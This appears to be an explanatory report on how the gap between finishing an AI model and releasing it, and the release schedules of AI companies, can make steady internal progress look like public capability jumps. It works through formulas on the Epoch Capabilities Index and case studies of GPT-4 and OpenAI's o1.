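# Internal development lag and release timing as sources of apparent AI capability jumps

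## What happens to an AI model between training and release?

Companies that build the strongest AI models run and test them for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, so the public sees AI progress mostly through releases. Occasionally a new model is far more capable than any released before it, and progress appears to have jumped. Research may have sped up, but the developer may also have held the model longer than usual, or built several intermediate versions without releasing them, so that a single release reflects many months of steady work. Forecasters and governments use these jumps to estimate the pace of AI progress, and to do that well they need to know what a developer does between the start of training and release.

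### From training data to a public product

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into stages, which often overlap in practice.

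After collecting and cleaning its data, a developer begins pretraining, which involves feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but is awkward to use because it continues a user's text instead of answering it.

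Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mainly from larger models and longer pretraining. So a model may acquire many of its impressive capabilities after the biggest and most expensive part of its training has ended.

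During post-training, developers also measure what the model can do (capability testing) and look for dangerous abilities or behaviour (safety testing). They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, and it is where the stages overlap most. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic wrote that it had deployed several versions for "provisional internal use and evaluation" throughout late-stage training. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects this and similar statements, including OpenAI's mention of internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set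 aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use. It also quotes OpenAI on its researchers' use of its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

Under limited access, only selected business partners, government testers and independent evaluators can use the model. Charnock and colleagues note that in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. General release comes last, when the public can use the model through an app or a programming interface, or download the weights.

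Some models are never released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) think it likely that a growing number of models will be used only inside the companies that develop them, possibly for as long as they are in use. In interviews conducted by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The group was small, and its answers were predictions about future models.

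### What "finished" leaves open

When a developer says it has finished training a model, it often means that the last large training run is over. What the public eventually uses can still change a good deal after that.

The developer can train the model further, for example with another round of post-training if a safety test finds a problem. This changes the model's weights. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular moments, and it may choose an earlier one over the last. Most checkpoints are never released. A snapshot is the fixed version that a developer releases or tests, and its date is the day its own training ended.

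A company can release a different model from the one it first trained. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". One researcher told Field, Douglas and Krueger that he expected companies to train a large base model, withhold it because it costs too much to run and rivals could distil it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The best public model would then be weaker than the best internal one, even if it were released without delay.

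The product around the model changes too. ChatGPT combines several models with web access and content filters. Extra software, which engineers call scaffolding, lets a model plan and use tools, so the same weights can do more in one product than in another, but a filter can hide an ability that the model still has. Work on the model also continues after release, so one name on a chart can cover several versions. OpenAI first published a model called GPT-4o in May 2024, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large table of models, lists a version from November of that year.

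### Six dates for one model

The stages overlap and the work continues, so "when did this model exist?" has several defensible answers. Heron, an invented model from an invented company, is an example.

| Event | Date | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | 10 January | 248 |
| Staff start using a checkpoint for real work | 20 March | 179 |
| Post-training ends | 30 April | 138 |
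| The company announces Heron | 2 June | 105 |
| Limited access begins | 16 June | 91 |
| General release | 15 September | 0 |

The release lag is the time between a snapshot's date and its release to the public. For Heron it is 138 days, if the company releases the version it finished on 30 April. Counting from the announcement gives 105 days, and counting from the end of pretraining gives 248. Each count is correct, but the longest is more than twice the shortest, so any claim about how long a company held a model before release needs a starting point. For example, people who cite the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally before release should say which event they are counting from.

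The release interval is the time between two successive public releases. If the company's previous model, Wren, came out on 15 March, the interval before Heron is 184 days. Lag and interval can vary independently. For example, a company that releases a new model every month may finish training each one a year before its release.

Outsiders rarely know all six dates. They nearly always know the day of general release, often the day of the announcement, and only sometimes the end of training. For some unreleased models, they know when training ended but have no release date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a report that METR published on 5 November 2026 after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The report covers three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September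 to October. On the day of the report, all outsiders could say about the July model's lag was that it would exceed three months if the model were ever released. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022 that may never come out.

### How to put a number on capability

Measuring how far ahead a company's private models are requires a measure of ability as well as the length of the lag. The usual measure is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be competition mathematics problems or software repairs. A single benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too near the top for the test to distinguish them.

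The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model earns a higher number by doing better on harder benchmarks. The two models in a comparison need not have sat the same tests, as long as enough other models link those tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

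expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model should score 50% when C equals D. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at ECI 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. The same ten-point difference in ECI can look like a modest gain on one benchmark and a large one on another, which is a good reason not to infer a jump in capability from a single benchmark.

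Epoch AI's scores have no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. The uncertainty is considerable. A 2026 edition of Epoch's model table puts GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. That interval is about ten points wide, which is more than the roughly eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI's calculation uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it. Dates matter only when someone plots the scores over time and has to choose which of a model's dates to use. For most recent models in the Epoch AI table, the version's release date is the same as the date of first publication. For OpenAI's o3, the two are 117 days apart, with first publication on 20 December 2024 and the version's release on 16 April 2025. Moving one point on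 a chart by almost four months makes the line steeper on one side of the point and flatter on the other, even though no model has changed.

The hidden gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public model. Suppose Wren, the public model, scores 140, Heron scores 148, and by September the company also has a half-trained successor to Heron that scores 151. On 14 September, the hidden gap is 11 points. Heron's release two days later shrinks it to 3 points but doesn't close it, because the successor is still unreleased.

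An apparent jump is a rise in public capability larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time since the last release. If this company's public models had been gaining one point a month, they should have gained about six points in six months. Heron gained eight, so its release counts as an apparent jump. The word "apparent" means that the definition doesn't specify a cause. The two extra points could come from faster research or from a change in what the company chose to publish and when. They could also come from measurement noise if the interval is as wide as the one around GPT-5.5.

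### The dispute over "internal deployment"

Writers on AI governance define internal deployment in two ways, and the difference affects what counts as hidden. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026) adopt the same definition in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and Pistillo notes that Meta's safety framework has similar wording. Acharya and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also allow for access by a few outside experts with the company's permission. Under the strict definition, internal deployment ends on the day of release, even if staff keep using the model in the same way.

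Charnock and colleagues think this leaves out too much. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", those that shape its own research and infrastructure: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety work and keeping the core systems running. Whether customers can also buy the model doesn't affect how much freedom it has inside the company, what controls surround it or how much it speeds up research, and these are what a regulator would want to know. They propose the name "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can access. They concede that outsiders may find it especially hard to judge how capable the most advanced unreleased models are.

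That concession matters a lot for release timing, because a finished model that nobody at the company uses widens the hidden gap just as much as one that writes half the company's code. Use still matters because, as Kwon and Casper emphasize, a company that applies its best system to its own research affects what it can release later and how soon. It helps to have separate terms for who can access a model and what the company does with it.

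Neither definition settles when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper complain that there is no clear border inside a company between "research", which regulation tends to exempt, and "deployment", which it covers. Anthropic's phrase about Opus 4.6, "provisional internal use and evaluation", fits both. Two honest employees would be more likely to name different months for the start of internal use than for any of Heron's other five dates.

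From here on, internal deployment means the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it too. Charnock and colleagues also include publicly available models, but this definition is broader than theirs because it includes ordinary office work as well as privileged tasks. An unreleased model is one that the general public cannot use, including a model under limited access.

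## How does steady progress inside a laboratory become steps outside it?

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. "To me, it all feels pretty continuous," Altman replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Fridman said that it did feel like leaps from the outside. Altman wondered whether OpenAI should therefore release models "even more iteratively", since it did not want to give the world "shock updates".

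Both men could have been right, because a company's staff may get a slightly better model every few weeks while its customers wait months for the next version and then receive all of the improvement at once. A few lines of algebra give the size of the public steps and the amount of capability hidden between them.

### From a straight line to a staircase

Suppose that capability inside one company rises at a constant rate, r. On a chart it is a straight line. The company releases its model number i on the date Rᵢ, after a release lag of Lᵢ, so the date of the snapshot is

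Sᵢ = Rᵢ − Lᵢ

On release day, the public gets a model as good as the company's best on the earlier date Sᵢ. Public capability then stays flat until the next release, on Rᵢ₊₁, so its chart looks like a staircase. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives one version of its data the same shape by carrying the best score so far forward each day until a better model comes out.

The height of a step is the progress that the company made between the two snapshots:

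step = r × (Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ)

Writing each snapshot date as a release date minus a lag gives

step = r × [(Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) − (Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ)]

which is the rate multiplied by the release interval minus the change in the lag. The length of the lag drops out. Only a change in it affects the size of the step.

The hidden gap at any moment is r multiplied by the time since the public model's snapshot. It grows every day and reaches its peak just before the next release:

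hidden gap just before a release = r × [(Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) + Lᵢ]

hidden gap just after it = r × Lᵢ₊₁

A release narrows the gap between a company's internal and public capability, and the public step equals the amount by which the gap narrows. The remaining gap is the progress the company made during the new model's lag, which stays internal.

### The same research at four release schedules

A realistic value for r is about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month. Epoch AI estimated that the best public score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Its later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points a year, four release schedules produce the following results, with times in months and capability in ECI points.

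| Release interval | Previous model's lag | New model's lag | Time between snapshots | Step | Hidden gap just before release | Hidden gap just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 18.75 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 22.5 | 23.75 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 7.5 | 16.25 | 8.75 |

Research moves at the same speed in every row, and yet the largest step is nine times the smallest.

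With a constant lag, the size of the step depends only on how often the company releases. Releases every two months produce steps of 2.5 points, and yearly releases produce steps of 15. The lag itself creates no steps. If a company published each day's checkpoint exactly seven months late, the public would see smooth progress, even though the company's internal model would always be 8.75 points ahead. A company with no lag that released once a year would still produce steps of 15 points.

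A change in the lag is more misleading. If the lag falls from seven months to one between releases a year apart, the two snapshots are 18 months apart. The public gets 18 months of research after a wait of 12, and anyone who divides the step by the wait concludes that progress is running at 22.5 points a year, 1.5 times the true rate. If the lag rises from one month to seven, the public gets only six months of research in a year and sees a slowdown to half the true rate. In general,

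apparent rate = r × (1 − change in lag ÷ release interval)

The 15-point yearly step is large, but it is not an apparent jump, because the trend predicts 15 points a year. It will still startle people who compare each step with the previous one, especially if they are used to 2.5-point steps. For a single company with a steady r, an apparent jump occurs only when the lag shrinks.

In the invented example of Heron and Wren, Heron gained eight points where the trend predicted six, and its lag was about four and a half months. If Wren's lag was six and a half months, the two models' snapshots were taken eight months apart, and ordinary research progress of one point a month accounts for the whole gain.

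### Why a shrinking lag cannot speed things up for long

Over several releases, the lags in the middle cancel, because each of them makes one step smaller and the next one larger by the same amount. The total public rise from release 0 to release n is

r × [(Rₙ − R₀) − (Lₙ − L₀)]

so only the first lag and the last one matter. A fall from seven months to one makes a single year's progress look 50% too fast. Spread over five years of releases, the same fall makes the trend only 10% too steep, because 66 months of research came out in 60. There is also a floor. A company with a lag of seven months can catch up by seven months at most, and after that its public models can improve only as fast as its research does. There is no such limit on a growing lag, since a company can stop releasing altogether.

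If releases are evenly spaced and the lag shrinks by the same amount each time, steady progress inside the laboratory still appears as a straight line in public, but the line is too steep. It bends upwards when the lag starts shrinking and back down when it stops, which matters to forecasters who look for bends in a trend. Evidence that lags have been getting shorter is therefore a reason to think that recent research has been slower than the public chart suggests.

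The rate of 15 points a year used above is open to the same doubt because it comes from public releases. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by 25.8 points in the 21 months between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or just under 15 points a year. If the lag between developing and releasing record-setting models had shrunk by three months over that period, the gain would have taken 24 months of research, and the internal rate would be about 13 points a year.

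### Leaving versions out

If a company completes k versions between two public ones and releases none of them, the next release combines k + 1 small steps into one. If the versions are d months apart, then

step = (k + 1) × r × d

If a company completes a version every two months, each scoring 2.5 points higher than the last, and releases only the sixth, the public sees one 15-point step instead of six smaller ones.

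OpenAI's releases in the winter of 2025–26 show how the same progress could have looked different on another release schedule. GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December with an ECI of 155.07. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.3 Codex added 1.15 points in February, GPT-5.4 Pro another 2.33 in March and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.16 in April. If OpenAI had not released the February and March models, the public would have seen nothing new for more than four months and then a step of 6.64 points. The headlines would probably have been different, even though most of the step would have been on trend, since 15 points a year comes to about five and a half over the same period.

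Keeping those two models private would not have changed the lag of GPT-5.5 Pro. A company could truthfully report that every model it released came out within weeks of being finished, even if it had skipped releasing others. Outsiders would also need to know about the skipped versions.

Switching to more frequent releases also steepens the public trend line, even if research has not sped up. When the lag is constant, the average gap between internal and public capability is r multiplied by the sum of the lag and half the release interval. With a three-month lag, that comes to 11.25 points for yearly releases and 5 points for releases every two months. A company that switches from the slower schedule to the faster one therefore narrows its average gap by 6.25 points, and a chart of the best public score on each day will steepen during the switch.

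Epoch AI addresses this with a second version of its daily data, in which a straight line, rather than a flat stretch, connects each record-setting model to the next. For a single company with a constant lag, this recovers the internal line exactly, but shifted later by the length of the lag. It does not correct for a changing lag, because the endpoints of each line are already misplaced. Epoch AI reached the same general conclusions with both versions, so more frequent releases do not seem to have produced the acceleration it found.

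### Months of lag and points of capability

People often describe a company's private lead in months, but converting that lag into a gap in capability requires the rate of progress, r.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from public models, then subtracted a lag from the resulting date because the company would have the system before the public did. Their central estimate of this lag was 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. At 15 ECI points a year, a lag of 1.2 months would put the company's internal systems 1.5 points ahead of public ones, and a lag of six months would put them 7.5 points ahead.

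If research speeds up, more unreleased progress builds up during the same lag. Lifland's central estimate was that superhuman coders would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and the two forecasters attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms and half to computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast. A lag of 1.2 months would then leave about seven ECI points of progress unreleased, assuming the ECI still meant much at such levels.

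The public can also miss a speed-up. Suppose research at a company with a seven-month lag doubles its pace on 1 January. No model released before August can reflect this, because those models all come from snapshots taken the previous year. A growing lag can hide a speed-up for longer. Suppose a company releases once a year, and r doubles to 30 points a year just after one snapshot while the lag rises from one month to seven. The next snapshot comes six months after the last, so the public sees a step of 15 points, the same as if nothing had changed. But the hidden gap just after release has grown from 2.5 points to 17.5.

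Conversions between months and points are only approximate. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones, and found that since January 2026 the open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. This is a gap between two groups of public models, not a release lag, but the same arithmetic should apply, and at 15 points a year a four-month gap would be 5 points rather than the 8 measured.

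### Several companies at once

Most charts of AI progress show the overall frontier, meaning the best public score from any company. Suppose six equally capable companies each release one model a year with the same lag. If they spread their releases evenly, a new model sets the record every two months and the frontier rises in steps of 2.5 points, although each company's own models improve in steps of 15. If all six release on the same day, the frontier rises 15 points that day and then stays flat for a year.

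Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, shows the effect of staggered releases. By Epoch AI's figures, it scored 7.2 points higher than Google's previous best public model, an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro released in June. Someone who used only Google's models would have seen a large step. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in the meantime, so the frontier rose by only 2.8 points.

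Releases on the same day do not divide progress at the frontier in this way. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus 4.6 scored five points higher than Anthropic's previous best model, but just below a model OpenAI had released in December. GPT-5.3 Codex alone raised the frontier that day, by about 1.2 points.

Competition has made the frontier's steps frequent. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, the frontier rises about two points in seven weeks. The twelve rises in Epoch AI's frontier between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 averaged 2.2 points, which is close to that estimate and less than the width of the 90%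 interval around most of the scores.

Differences in capability between companies can produce apparent jumps even when every lag is constant. Suppose a leader and a follower three points behind it both improve by 15 points a year, and each releases yearly, six months apart. The trend predicts a rise of 7.5 points every half-year, but the frontier rises by 4.5 points when the follower releases and 10.5 when the leader does, so every release by the leader looks like an acceleration. If the follower falls 7.5 points or more behind, it never takes the lead, and the frontier goes back to the leader's yearly steps of 15.

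When companies stagger their releases, the public frontier rises in smaller steps, but the gap between each company's internal and public models does not shrink. In the example, each of the six companies has a three-month lag and is still 18.75 points ahead of its own public model just before a release. A government that saw only the frontier's 2.5-point steps could badly underestimate the capability of a single company's internal model.

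### Measures that double

Some measures of capability grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a given rate of success. If it doubles every D months, each release multiplies the public figure instead of adding to it:

multiplier = 2^((Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ) ÷ D)

Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate in 2025 was a doubling time of 4.5 months for the time horizon. At that pace, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.4 between snapshots two months apart and 6.3 between snapshots a year apart. If the lag falls from seven months to one between yearly releases, the snapshots are 18 months apart, which is enough for four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise. On the ECI, the same change of lag raised the step from 15 points to 22.5. A reader could mistake the two results for different events,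 one dramatic and one moderate.

The hidden gap also becomes a ratio. With a lag of four and a half months, the company's internal model can always handle tasks twice as long as its newly released one can. The difference is one hour when the public time horizon is one hour, and sixteen hours when it is sixteen. Epoch AI fits trends to the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns equal ratios into equal distances, so the formulas for the ECI apply again.

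### What the arithmetic assumes

The straight line inside the company is a simplification, because a company's best internal model also improves in steps as training runs finish, and some methods may bring sudden gains. In the Heron example, steady progress of one point a month over a lag of four and a half months would have left a hidden gap of four and a half points on release day. The gap was only three points because the best internal model was a half-trained successor. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a one-off jump in public scores as well as a faster trend. Release dates alone are not enough to tell whether such a jump came from the research or from the timing of releases.

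A single capability score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI found an acceleration on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics benchmarks, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If r does differ between skills, so does the hidden gap, and the same lag might hide a great deal of progress in mathematics but very little in other work.

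The formulas also treat a released model as identical to the best internal model on its snapshot date. Companies may prefer to sell something weaker and keep the full model for themselves, as some of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected. Let hᵢ be the number of points by which the released version falls short. The step is then

r × (Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ) − (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)

When capability rises 1.25 points a month, selling a version five points below the company's best model lowers public capability as much as four extra months of lag would. If the company later releases its full model, the public gains those five points at once, and the release counts as an apparent jump even though neither the research nor the lag has changed.

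## What do GPT-4 and o1 show about progress that was kept private?

The dates OpenAI has published for GPT-4 are enough to try the step formula on real models. Less is publicly known about o1, the company's first reasoning model, and the evidence does not fully support a popular claim about how long OpenAI kept it secret.

### What OpenAI had, and when

In the post that launched GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", or about March 2022, as a "test run" of a rebuilt training system. When it introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022.

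GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. That month the company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI released ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, it had already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, for at least three months. Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* puts the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 106 on the ECI and GPT-4 at 122. If the first ChatGPT was about as good as that June version, the gap between the public model and the private one was around 16 points at ChatGPT's release.

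### Six months, eight months and "finished training"

OpenAI gave two figures for the time it spent making GPT-4 safe. It said in its launch post that it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, and repeated that figure on its product page. But it reported eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration in the system card.

Six months before the release was mid-September 2022, a few weeks after training ended, and eight months before was mid-July, when the model was still training. Both figures could be right, since risk assessment covers more than alignment and can start during training. The eight-month figure may also come from counting the calendar months from August to March, including both. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI dated its work on the model and the release plan to "early August", a little over seven months before launch.

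OpenAI very probably meant "pre-training" when it wrote that GPT-4 had "finished training". The blogger Robert_AIZI (2023), in *GPT-4*, asked the day after the launch why OpenAI had not used that word if that was what it meant. OpenAI's testers worked with an early version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and with precursors of the launch version, which was trained further to be more helpful and less harmful. According to the product page, feedback from ChatGPT users also improved GPT-4's behaviour. ChatGPT had no public users before 30 November, so the weights must have kept changing for at least three months after training had "finished".

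The GPT-4 snapshot that customers received probably dates from between December 2022 and 10 March 2023, the day OpenAI ran an internal adversarial test on the launch version. If so, the lag from snapshot to release was between four days and three and a half months, not the seven months people usually quote.

Seven months is still a fair estimate of how long OpenAI kept most of GPT-4's ability private. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the finished one did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of the exams. According to the launch post, training on human feedback lowers exam performance unless engineers work to prevent it. But post-training greatly improved results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. The model OpenAI had in August could therefore pass the exams,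 but it was much worse at resisting popular falsehoods than the finished one.

### The same two training runs at two speeds

For exam-type ability, the useful dates are when the two big training runs ended. GPT-3.5's run ended between the start of January and the middle of March 2022. If GPT-4's ended in the middle of August, the runs ended five to seven and a half months apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out 104 days apart, or about three and a half months.

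Under the step formula, a shrinking lag makes research look faster than it is, and the lag shrank between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 was finished in mid-March, its abilities reached the public through ChatGPT eight and a half months later, while GPT-4 was released seven months after it was finished. The two launches were therefore only three and a half months apart, although the models were finished five months apart. Anyone who judged OpenAI's pace by those launches would have thought its research was moving about 1.5 times as fast as it was. Using the January date instead, the figure is 2.2.

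Software developers, by contrast, could already use two models, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, through OpenAI's paid programming interface (API). *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post from the time, dates their release to 15 March 2022. Both belong to the GPT-3.5 series, but OpenAI described them as new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its programming model, and its announcement was mostly about their ability to insert and edit text. The name GPT-3.5 came later, and in December 2022 AIwire (2022) still described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update.

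GPT-4 was released 364 days after text-davinci-002. The internal lag before release grew from at most ten weeks for text-davinci-002 to about seven months for GPT-4, so progress looked slower to developers than it was.

| Audience | First GPT-3.5 model | First access to GPT-4 | Wait | Apparent speed (true speed = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API developers | 15 March 2022 | 14 March 2023 at the earliest | 364 days | 0.4 to 0.6 |
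| ChatGPT subscribers | 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 104 days | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Free users of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Not at launch | – | – |

In March 2023, one person could have been convinced that AI progress was accelerating and another that it had slowed down, based on the same two training runs.

OpenAI's own staff had also been using GPT-4 before its launch, for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Microsoft was admitting people to its new Bing chatbot from a waiting list, and Robert_AIZI noted that it was confirmed at GPT-4's launch that Bing ran on the model. Some of the public had therefore been using GPT-4 without knowing it. Only one partner company had access to GPT-4's ability to read images at first, so everyone else had to wait for that part of the improvement.

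How large the improvement seemed also depended on what people used the model for. OpenAI warned that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be "subtle" in casual conversation. A widely repeated comparison came from a simulated bar exam, on which, as Fortune (2023) reported, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Those percentiles exaggerate the improvement, since the scores were 298 and 213 out of 400. In the same set of exams, GPT-4 scored 4 in Advanced Placement calculus, up from GPT-3.5's 1, but both models scored 2 in English literature.

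ChatGPT caused far more excitement than its underlying model had in the spring. Buck and Anders recall in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that the reaction seemed to surprise everyone, including the people who had built ChatGPT. A model of the same class had already been on sale for eight and a half months. The main changes that November were the chat format, additional fine-tuning and free access.

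### How much of GPT-4's step was timing?

If the ECI is even roughly right, progress kept private accounts for little of the step of about 16 points. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose 8 points a year before April 2024, so five to seven and a half months of research is worth between three and five points. There is real doubt about the 16-point figure, because Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)*, from another edition of the table, has the June 2023 model at 113 instead of 106, and scores from different editions can't safely be subtracted from each other. Still, the step would have to be two-thirds smaller before timing could account for it.

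The more likely explanation for the jump is that GPT-3.5 was a test run of OpenAI's training system, and GPT-4 was the large model the system was built for. People inside the company would also have seen a big step, but earlier, in August 2022. The step may have surprised OpenAI's researchers less than it surprised everyone else, because the company had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

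In March 2023, hold_my_fish, a commenter on Robert_AIZI's post, argued that progress had slowed. GPT-3 came a year after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came three years after GPT-3, so if the two steps were about equally large, progress had fallen to a third of its old speed. Another commenter, Gwern, found it curious that the gap was still very long even though GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. He recalled, without being certain, that OpenAI had stopped training GPT-3 around December 2019. If so, the two models finished training 32 months apart and were released roughly 33 months apart. The lag between training and release had hardly changed, so it can't explain a slowdown. Whether progress slowed depends on how large the steps were, which hold_my_fish admitted was a subjective impression.

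### If GPT-4 had come out in August 2022

If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as the main training run ended, developers would have received it in the summer of 2022, five months after text-davinci-002, and progress would have looked extraordinary to them. ChatGPT would probably have run on GPT-4 from the start, or at least offered it. The famous leap from ChatGPT to GPT-4 in March 2023 would not have happened.

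Progress after GPT-4 would have looked much slower. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus, but its lead would have lasted about a year and a half. Commentators in 2023 would have had much more apparent evidence that AI was hitting a wall, even though every company's training runs could have been exactly the same.

An August release would have been a rougher product. In one of OpenAI's published tests, the early fine-tuned version gave steps for making a dangerous chemical at home, and the March version refused. The earlier release would also have shown rivals what was possible seven months sooner, and they might have responded, so later progress would not simply have followed the same pattern at earlier dates.

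### Did OpenAI keep o1 secret for ten months?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) cited two unnamed people who said several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that the researchers said could threaten humanity. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relayed the story and gave the project's name, Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Press accounts credited it with solving grade-school mathematics.

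On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, mentions that rumours had called it "strawberry".

Buck and Anders write that o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas and that OpenAI "kept it secret for 10 months". They cite the dates in a footnote, which says that Q* existed at least since November 2023 and that o1 came out in September 2024. The dates are 294 days apart, or about 10 months, but that is the time between a newspaper story about a project and the release of a model.

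Q* may well have been an early stage of the work that led to o1, though the footnote offers no evidence for it. Even after a promising result, researchers have to find out whether the method works on harder problems, train a large model with it, and do the post-training and testing needed for release. The reported result was also modest as a capability. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions in March 2023, although it had seen part of that benchmark's training set. If the press accounts were right, researchers would have been excited by how Q* solved the problems. Its measured capability might have added nothing to the hidden gap.

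The end of the ten months is no more certain than the beginning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores for o1, but the company released only o1-preview, "an early version". *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and o1-preview in the 62nd. The stronger model was still unfinished, since OpenAI (2024) called it "the next update, currently in development".

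OpenAI may have kept a research method private for ten months or more, which matters to rivals and to anyone forecasting AI progress. That period isn't a release lag, which is measured from the date o1-preview's training ended.

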